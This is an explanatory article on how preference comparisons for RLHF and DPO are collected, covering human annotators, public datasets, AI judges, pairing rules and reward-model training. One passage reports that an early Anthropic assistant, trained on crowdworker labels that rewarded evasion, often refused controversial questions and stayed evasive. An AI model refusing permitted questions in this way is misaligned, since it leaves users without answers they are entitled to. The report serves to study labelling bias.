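# Collecting preference comparisons for training language models: human ranking, public datasets and AI labelling

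## What a preference comparison contains

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person or model judged better. Language model developers collect thousands of these comparisons and use them late in training, once a model already writes fluent text, to move it towards the answers people want.

One such record comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many different language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, replied with only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that this was only true as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's reply. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this pair as the running example in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.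 The label doesn't record whether the person knew the right name or just liked the longer, more careful reply. One comparison can't settle that, though thousands of varied ones might.

Developers use the comparisons in one of two procedures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score that predicts which response people would prefer. The developer then tunes the policy, the language model being trained, to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In both procedures, comparisons are most useful for qualities that no program can check. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) assigns tasks with checkable answers, such as maths, to a newer, separate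 kind of training, and reserves preference data for language style and other tastes that are hard to quantify.

### Where the prompts, responses and labels come from

The prompts, responses and labels in a comparison can come from different sources. A team's three main options are to pay annotators to compare responses it has sampled from a model (human ranking), to reuse a published dataset, or to have a language model, the AI judge, decide which response is better (AI labelling).

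| Option | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ranking | Users of an earlier model, or the annotators | Usually the policy or a close relative of it | Paid annotators |
| Public datasets | Crowdworkers, forum users or others, as the publisher chose | Models or people, as the publisher chose | The publisher's annotators or AI judge |
| AI labelling | An existing prompt collection, or a language model | One or more language models | An AI judge |

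OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example of human ranking. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took prompts from OpenAI's customers and from their own annotators, sampled responses from their own models, and had about 40 contractors supply the labels. Every step can also be automated. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a small language model play a randomly drawn persona, write that persona's side of a conversation, and then write two candidate replies to the last message. A second, larger model chose the better reply. This produced more than 100,000 comparisons for each of two tasks, none of them written or labelled by a person.

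Most real projects fall between those two. A team might take the prompts from a public dataset, discard the old responses, sample new ones from its own policy and give them to an AI judge. The policy usually learns more from its own responses, called on-policy responses. In *Constitutional AI*, which describes Anthropic's early method of AI labelling, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a similar mixture. They started with prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers from a model, sampled pairs of responses from their own model and had an AI judge label the pairs for harmlessness. They kept their human labels for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets.

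Some pairs can be labelled without a judge. In maths, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes another method. The developers gave a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, so that it wrote a fluent but bad response, and paired this with a good response from a weaker model. The bad response had to come from the stronger model because otherwise the reward model could have told the two responses apart too easily.

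### From labels to scores

A label records only a direction, and a reward model has to output a number. The bridge between them is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Elo system that rates chess players. It gives every response a hidden positive strength, and assumes that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as exp(r), where r is a score that can take any value, the formula becomes

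P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two responses have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A wins 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Under this model, a gap of 1 point means that about one label in four should favour the weaker response, even if every annotator is paying attention.

Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Scores for different prompts can't be reliably compared either, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. A developer could add any amount to all the scores for one prompt without changing how well they fit the labels.

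The formula also assumes, fairly crudely, that people's preferences among responses to a prompt fit on a single scale. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody had a preference. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, which seems about right.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They run it on both responses in a comparison and adjust it to reduce this loss:

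loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

If the reward model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen response scores 3 points lower, it is 3.05. The size of each correction is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, so it is 27% of the maximum when the chosen response leads by 1 point and 95% when it trails by 3. The comparisons that most contradict the current scores therefore produce the largest corrections. This helps the model learn, but a mislabelled easy pair also produces a large correction.

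The loss does not depend on how much better the chosen response was, although annotators often record this. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA, they rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. Developers commonly keep only which response was preferred and discard the strength of the preference. For Llama 2, however, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores, so that clear wins had to produce larger gaps. It removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

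*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same pairs and nearly the same loss, but replaces the reward model's score with β × log(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it). The constant β controls how far the policy may drift from the starting model. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, pushing hardest on pairs the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

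### Why compare, instead of writing or grading

Developers also train models to imitate good responses written by people, usually before training on preferences. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But good responses are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single right answer. Picking the better of two attempts is much easier. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, this holds for AI judges as well as for people.

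Annotators can compare attempts at some tasks they couldn't perform themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be very hard for a person to demonstrate by controlling the robot's joints. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The robot learned the backflip from about an hour of these comparisons.

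The other alternative is to ask annotators to grade each response, but one annotator's 7 out of 10 is another's 5, and the same annotator's grades may drift over an afternoon. A comparison removes much of that variation because one person judges both responses at the same time. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

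A comparison contains no absolute information about quality. The chosen response can be mediocre or wrong, as long as it is better than its rival. Training still works fairly well despite this. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on what was left. Imitating the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from copying weaker models. DPO on the same responses, each paired with its even weaker rival, raised the average slightly, to 64.5.

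A toy experiment in the same paper illustrates the mechanism. Geng and colleagues started with a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected if the model copied those answers. They also used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, and the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word a new heading. The model had learned to add headings and didn't stop at three. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1.

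In Geng and colleagues' larger experiments, the chosen response could not be much worse than what the model already produced. Above that level, the difference in quality between the two responses mattered most. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) extends the idea to questions for which no correct answer is available, training models to prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers.

If the chosen responses in a dataset differ from the rejected ones in some irrelevant way, training can amplify that difference too.

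### Noise and bias

Errors in labels can be random, which is called label noise, or lean in one direction, which is called systematic bias. Collecting more labels partly cancels the noise but does not cancel the bias. This distinction matters throughout the choice between human and AI labels.

Some noise in preference labels comes from lapses of attention. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person would answer any comparison at random, however obvious the right choice. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so about 5% of labels on even the easiest pairs would be wrong. If three people label each pair independently and the majority decides, the error rate drops to about 0.7%. Including the 10% in the formula also helps, because it keeps one odd label on an easy pair from counting as strong evidence when the reward model is trained. For language, the disagreement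 is much larger than 5%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, though some of the disagreement surely reflects differences in taste.

Anthropic's assistant from before Constitutional AI shows how bias in comparisons can affect a model. Crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies to harmful prompts, so the model often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. Collecting more labels from the same people would only have made it more consistently evasive.

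Collecting a second label on the same pair reveals noise when the two labels disagree, but it doesn't reveal a shared bias, which pushes all the labels in the same direction. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 verdicts from their AI judge on each pair, shuffling the order of the two responses, and took the majority. On the helpfulness data, an average of 92% of the verdicts matched the majority, so very little noise can have remained after the vote. But they point out that a judge's consistent verdicts may not match people's. To check whether they do, a team needs an audit set of comparisons that people have labelled carefully and that the team keeps out of training.

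### From human comparisons to mixed sources

The modern line of work starts in 2017 with Christiano and colleagues, whose annotators compared clips of Atari games and simulated robots. From 2019 AI labs applied the method to language models, first for narrow tasks such as summarization and by 2022 for general instructions with InstructGPT. People supplied the labels throughout. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. AI-written labels arrived in December 2022 with Constitutional AI. In 2023 UltraFeedback provided a public dataset of model-written responses with AI judgments, and DPO gave small teams a cheap way to train on it. By 2024 the open Tülu 3 recipe used GPT-4o to score responses to 271,000 prompts. Developers also continued to use human labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA reward model trained on human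 votes from the Arena website, synthetic safety data and HelpSteer3, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same blend. In October 2026 *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) still reported newly collected preference data in its training mix. NVIDIA is unusually open about its preference data. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels is unknown for the latest models in general.

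## Choosing which responses to compare

Before anyone can label a comparison, the team has to decide which model generates the responses, how many to sample for each prompt, and which two to pair. A label only gives the policy information about how the two responses differ, so even accurate labels are wasted if the pairs are poorly chosen.

### Responses from the policy itself

The usual advice is to sample the responses from the policy. Suppose the policy sometimes invents book titles. If one of its answers to a history question cites a real book and another cites an invented one, training on a label that prefers the first makes invented titles less likely. If other models had written the answers, the label might penalise a mistake that the policy never makes.

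In reinforcement learning, data is strictly on-policy only if the latest version of the policy produced it. The term has a looser meaning for preference data. Lambert uses it for responses from the current family of models, such as the SFT checkpoint that the next stage of training starts from, and acknowledges that there is little published evidence on how much this matters.

Even on-policy responses become outdated, because the policy changes during training while the dataset stays fixed. Once DPO's implicit reward for the chosen response is 4 points higher than for the rejected one, the weight on that pair's gradient is below 2% of its maximum. Further training on the old pairs then changes the policy little, and they may not contain the new policy's mistakes.

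In RLHF the reward model also becomes outdated. It is trained to score responses like those in its training data, but the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, which may look quite different. A reward model trained on answers with two or three bold headings hasn't been trained to score an answer with 81 of them, and may well give it the top score. Developers deal with this by sampling from the updated policy, collecting new labels and retraining the reward model. Lambert notes that Meta collected its Llama 2 preference data in 14 stages.

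### Matching the reward model to the policy

A reward model can also fit the policy badly from the start. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. They then used PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, to train the same starting policy, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

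Nine of the reward models started from Tülu checkpoints and were trained on prompts like those in the PPO run. They raised the policy's average to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Three others, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, from 69.4 to 72.9, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. The same three did best at picking the best of 16 finished responses. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

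*RewardBench 2* gives only limited support to the claim that the responses in a preference dataset should be on-policy, though Lambert, one of its co-authors, cites it as evidence for this. The paper uses "on-policy" to describe the checkpoint from which the reward model started. One of the three Llama-based reward models was trained on the same comparisons as several successful Tülu-based ones, so the responses can't explain its failure.

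Two other runs come closer to testing the effect of the data. With Tülu-based reward models trained only on Skywork, an outside collection of 80,000 comparisons, the policy scored 57.0 and 58.5. When Malik and colleagues added the Tülu 3 comparisons, some of which contain responses from the Tülu SFT model, the score rose to 60.4. But the PPO run also used the Tülu 3 prompts, so familiar prompts may have helped as much as familiar responses.

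### When other models' responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested how the source of the responses affects training. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, trying every order of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many different models. The model in training wrote the on-policy responses to the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets, so the labels had the same source. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

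| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own. Once Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, however, it gained more from its own responses, and training on UltraFeedback first and its own responses second beat two rounds on its own responses by 14 points. Phi-2 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B both got worse when they trained on their own responses first. Pythia 6.9B got worse with either kind of data in the first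 round, though slightly less with UltraFeedback's.

A plausible explanation is that a weak policy rarely writes a good answer, so comparing two of its answers reveals little about what a good one looks like. Sun and colleagues tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, sampled from Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Variety mattered more in the first round of training, and quality mattered more in the second. In the first round, the Llama responses raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round, after a first on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. Zephyr's own responses produced the largest second-round gain, 12.5 points.

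Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing between the two kinds of data:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the policy and two from the outside dataset.
2. Have the judge compare each of the policy's responses with each of the outside ones.
3. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, train on-policy. Otherwise use the outside data.

The policy's share of wins was 62% for Llama 3, 40% for the untrained Zephyr, 66% for Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback, and 23% for Phi-2. The formula in the paper gives the outside data's share, but the algorithm and the results only make sense if it gives the policy's. The test failed once, for Zephyr after an on-policy round. Zephyr's responses won 58% of the time, but UltraFeedback then improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for on-policy data.

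The test would need only a couple of hundred prompts to tell a 40% share from a 60% one. The exact gains are less reliable because they come from one benchmark and one small judge. With a different training loss, SLiC-HF, Llama 3's score fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when on-policy data followed off-policy data, an order that had worked well with DPO.

### Learning from two weaker models

Geng and colleagues' work on weak responses, which they call delta learning, suggests that when a weak policy needs other models' responses, a stronger model doesn't have to write them. In the control for their experiment with bold headings, both answers in a pair had three headings, and DPO raised the average by only 0.2. The difference between the answers must therefore have caused the jump to 81.

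Geng and colleagues then tested general quality instead of headings. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B each answered 50,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the 8B model on the paired answers. The 8B model's answer was always the chosen one, so the model was never trained on a chosen response better than its own.

| Training of the 8B model | Average over eight benchmarks | Change |
|---|---|---|
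| None | 63.9 | |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | −1.2 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 | +0.4 |
| DPO with the labels reversed | 63.2 | −0.7 |

A gain of 0.4 points is small, but seven of the eight benchmarks rose, and reversing the labels turned the gain into a loss.

In the more practical experiment, Geng and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 recipe, in which large models write the responses and GPT-4o scores them. They kept the prompts and the starting model, but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, with no judge. The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, and Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5. DPO on these pairs raised the starting model's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The same method also matched the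 original preference data for OLMo 2 7B, another open model, with an average of 55.0 compared with 54.8.

Treating the larger model's response as better is a crude rule. GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs. Yet when Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses, the average score was 62.9, no better than with the rule.

They also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. In both, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering both probabilities teaches the policy to avoid good behaviour when both responses are far better than its own. Pairing the two smallest models, 1.5B over 0.5B, gained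 only 2.1 points, probably because the chosen responses were so much weaker than the policy's.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Training a student to prefer a better teacher's labels over a worse teacher's moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Part of that difference points towards the truth, however poor both teachers are. The rest consists of their errors, which do harm if they line up with the student's own. The student improves when

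(a_c − a_r)(1 − a_s²) > a_s × overlap

Here a_c, a_r and a_s are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the truth. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. In a high-dimensional space, random errors are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. With an 80% accurate student and teachers at 70% and 60%, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to improve the student. The factor (1 − a_s²) shrinks as the student improves, so the same gap between teachers improves a better student less.

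A team training an 8B model in 2025 could therefore match a leading open recipe on benchmarks without a stronger model to write or judge the responses, though it needed two models whose ranking it knew in advance. The team behind Olmo 3, a later open model, adopted the contrast between stronger and weaker responses but still used a 32B model to write the stronger ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, so the team paired Qwen3 32B's responses with much weaker ones and used DPO.

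The idea also seems to carry over to long reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron 8B on maths solutions from a 7B model paired with solutions from a 3B model, without checking any answers. This worked about as well as DPO on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, where a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. When they replaced the 7B model with stronger ones, maths scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily.

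Lee and colleagues also built pairs from a single model in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Training on each combination raised the score from a base of 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. However, the results would look much the same if running DPO on any worked solutions improved the score.

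### Shortcuts when the same two models write every pair

The logistic regression proof covers most pairs of teachers because it draws their errors at random. Real models have habits. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that differs between them predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, express this as a formula. If the chosen model shows some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected model in a share p_r, then a guesser who looks only at that feature gets the label right with probability

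1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If 80% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones contain bullet points, someone who guesses which response was chosen from the bullet points alone will be right 70% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't reduce this figure, so the bias is systematic. The policy can lower its loss by writing more bullet points without writing better responses.

Curci and colleagues took a judged dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, with responses from many models, and rewrote its responses with one fixed pair of models at a time. Training on the original dataset raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with fixed pairs than with the original data. When Qwen3 4B's responses were chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's, the chosen response was longer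 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged dataset. But some OLMo 2 pairs barely differed in length and still gave poor results, so Curci and colleagues tried to identify the chosen response to maths problems from formatting alone for two pairs of models. They scored 83% for one pair and 100% for the other, where chance is 50%.

They then drew the responses from nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, and always marked the response from the higher tier as preferred. This helped three of the four policies they tried, most of all Gemma 2 2B, whose average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All four still did much worse than with the original judged data, so using a variety of models isn't enough to replace a judge.

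It isn't clear why fixed pairs worked for Geng and colleagues but failed for Curci and colleagues. The two studies used different writing models and mostly different policies. Curci and colleagues didn't test whether training recovered when the formatting differences were removed, so the shortcuts are a likely but unproven cause. A team that wants to try a fixed pair can at least check beforehand how well length and formatting predict its labels.

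### Which of the sampled responses to pair

Most teams sample more than two responses per prompt and then have to pick a pair. Four responses give 6 possible pairs, and thirty give 435. The rule for picking the pair determines the size of the quality gap between the two responses. The table gives the average gap in standard deviations, assuming that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve and that the judge makes no mistakes.

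| Pairing rule | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1.1 |
| Best of four against a random one of the other three | 1.4 |
| Best against worst of four | 2.1 |
| Best against worst of eight | 2.8 |
| Best against worst of thirty | 4.1 |

UltraFeedback and the datasets derived from it pair the best response with a random weaker one, which gives a quality gap only slightly larger than random pairing does. Pairing the best response with the worst gives a much larger gap from the same four judgments. Going from four responses to eight doubles the number of judgments and widens the best-to-worst gap by less than one standard deviation. If gains level off as the gap grows, as they did for Geng and colleagues, the wider gap may not be worth the extra judging.

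Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine pairing rules on UltraFeedback's prompts. Thirty open models wrote a response to each prompt and a large language model acted as the judge. Two of the rules are new forms of active selection, which uses the labels collected so far to decide what to label next. It works in a loop:

1. A group of small reward models predicts a score for each of the thirty responses. Their disagreement shows how uncertain each prediction is.
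2. The selection rule picks two responses. The rule called DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible. If one response has a predicted score of 2.0 give or take 0.5, and another −1.0 give or take 0.2, the plausible gap is 2.5 − (−1.2) = 3.7. The other new rule, DRTS, draws random scores from the plausible range, taking the highest response from one draw and the lowest from another.
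3. The judge labels that pair only, and the small reward models train on the new label before the next batch.

Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to tune the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains in percentage points for the main rules. The tuned model's gains are averages over four benchmarks, and the reward model's are on RewardBench 2.

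| Pairing rule | Responses judged per prompt | Tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Best against worst of thirty | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Active selection, DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
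| Active selection, DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Searching for the best response produced pairs of strong answers that were similar in quality, and it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The active rules matched best-against-worst pairing with two judgments per prompt instead of thirty. A model tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of the pairs they selected beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Lee and colleagues found something similar for reasoning, where the 5,000 pairs with the largest judged gaps did at least as well as the full 16,500. Reward models need more data, and took about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full datasets built without active selection.

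The fixed Qwen pair produced the best tuned model but by far the worst reward model. The reward model had probably learned to tell the two Qwen models apart, as one would expect from Curci and colleagues' argument. The fixed pair lost much of its advantage under two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, while the active rules still ranked near the top.

At least about half of the average gain from the large-gap rules came from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge picks the winner. Pairing the best response with the worst did no better than random pairing on maths word problems, and did worse on following precise instructions. Choosing the extremes may also select the responses on which the judge's biases are strongest.

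Active selection reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of computation. Thirty models still had to answer every prompt, and for these experiments Melikidze and colleagues had the judge score all the responses in advance. When an AI judge is cheap to run, a team may do better to sample four or eight responses, judge them all and pair the best with the worst. Active selection makes most sense when people supply the labels, because each label then costs far more than another sampled response. Melikidze and colleagues tested it only with an AI judge, but pairs with a large gap should also be easier for people to label correctly.

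## Having people rank the responses

A human label costs far more than another sampled response, so most of the work in human ranking goes into making the labels worth paying for. Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Still, four teams have described their process in enough detail to follow step by step. OpenAI described how it collected rankings for InstructGPT, Anthropic described its collection in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and Meta described a much larger one in *Llama 2* (2023). The fullest recent account is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which covers a public NVIDIA dataset.

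| Collection | Annotators | Task | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Rank 4 to 9 responses | Rankings for about 33,000 training prompts |
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers, of whom about 20 supplied most of the early data | Choose between two replies during a live chat | About 162,000 comparisons |
| Llama 2 | People who had passed four tests | Choose one of two responses and grade the difference on four levels | 1.4 million comparisons |
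| HelpSteer3 | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions | Grade the difference on six levels, with 3 to 5 people per pair | 40,476 comparisons |

### Recruiting and screening annotators

OpenAI hired its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice harmful or offensive text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked responses that the researchers had already ranked, and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough pass mark for flagging and ranking was 75% agreement with the researchers. That is a demanding standard, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time when judging summaries in an earlier task.

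Meta's four tests covered language skills, sensitive topics, grading and writing. In the grading test, candidates had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

Anthropic hardly tested its workers' ability to judge responses. It recruited experienced US workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and kept those who had the most sophisticated and varied conversations with its models, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. When Anthropic's researchers checked afterwards, the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. This casts some doubt on the theory, although the pairs may have been unusually hard.

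Tests don't guarantee consistent labels either. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without testing it, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the tested group. The safest approach is probably the one in *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser. Prospective annotators did a paid trial of a few hours on the real task, and the researchers checked their work by hand.

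General screening also can't replace expertise. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and maths prompts, software engineering experience for code prompts, and fluency in the language for prompts in other languages.

### Writing the instructions

Annotators need to know which response to choose when one is more helpful and the other is more accurate. InstructGPT's guidelines define helpful, truthful and harmless responses, with examples of each. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling the reward model's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were the qualities the researchers really cared about.

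Anthropic mostly let workers use their intuition about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. It hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. In conversations meant to provoke harmful behaviour, it told workers to choose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there. This suited the study of attacks, but Anthropic's researchers believe it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend that others have workers choose the better reply, so that the conversation moves in a good direction.

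Meta avoided some of these conflicts by collecting helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines, and training a reward model on each. The helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of held-out helpfulness labels, while the safety model predicted 56.2% of them.

HelpSteer3's instructions are the most detailed of the four. Annotators first flag prompts that they shouldn't judge, including requests for medical or legal advice and questions that depend on events after July 2024. They then rate each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. After that, they compare the two responses and have to justify their choice in a sentence or two. People who label code also check that it has enough comments and follows an established style.

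### Rankings, pairs and graded scales

InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains

K(K − 1) / 2

pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ties reduce the number of usable pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to use them when two responses seemed about equally good. Ranking saves a lot of reading, because 36 separate pairs would contain 72 responses instead of nine.

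Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons, but these contain much less information than 36 independent ones, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. A single mistake can also make several labels wrong. If the annotator ranks the worst response first because they believe an invented fact in it, eight of the 36 labels are wrong.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model, they first shuffled all the pairs together. The model could then train on the same response eight times in one pass through the data, and it overfitted. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step solved the problem. It also took less computation, because the model had to process each of the nine responses only once. A team that collects rankings should also keep all the pairs from a prompt on the same side of the split between training and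 test data. Otherwise the test will partly measure how well the reward model has memorized responses from training.

Anthropic collected comparisons inside a live chat. The worker wrote a message, picked one of two replies and continued the conversation from it, which produced about four comparisons per conversation. This makes the follow-up questions realistic, but comparisons from the same conversation aren't independent.

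Most interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is. In *Llama 2*, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of held-out labels when the annotator had called the chosen response significantly better, but 54.7%, close to chance, when the annotator had called it negligibly better or was unsure. Close comparisons therefore add little, and a graded scale lets a team drop them later. Anthropic dropped every comparison at the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

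But a grade may not mean the same thing to different groups of annotators. In HelpSteer3, people managed by Scale AI mostly said that one response was clearly better, while people managed by another company, Translated, gave many more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier.

Comparing two responses may not be more reliable than grading them one at a time, though this is a common reason for collecting comparisons. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 items from Anthropic's dataset in both ways. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.48 for individual grades and 0.43 for comparisons. When they converted the individual grades into preferences,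 the two methods had similar agreement, at 0.38 and 0.40.

Only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements under one method also had them under the other. When the same student judged the same pair both ways, the two verdicts matched only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. The instructions were deliberately vague, so a professional team might do better. Still, disagreement between two annotators doesn't necessarily mean that the pair itself is ambiguous.

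### Calibrating and collecting in batches

Before collecting comparisons at full scale, researchers should label some of the same items as the annotators. For WebGPT, OpenAI's researchers completed about 100 tasks that every annotator also had to do. The researchers tracked how often annotators agreed with them (74% by the end) and with each other (73%).

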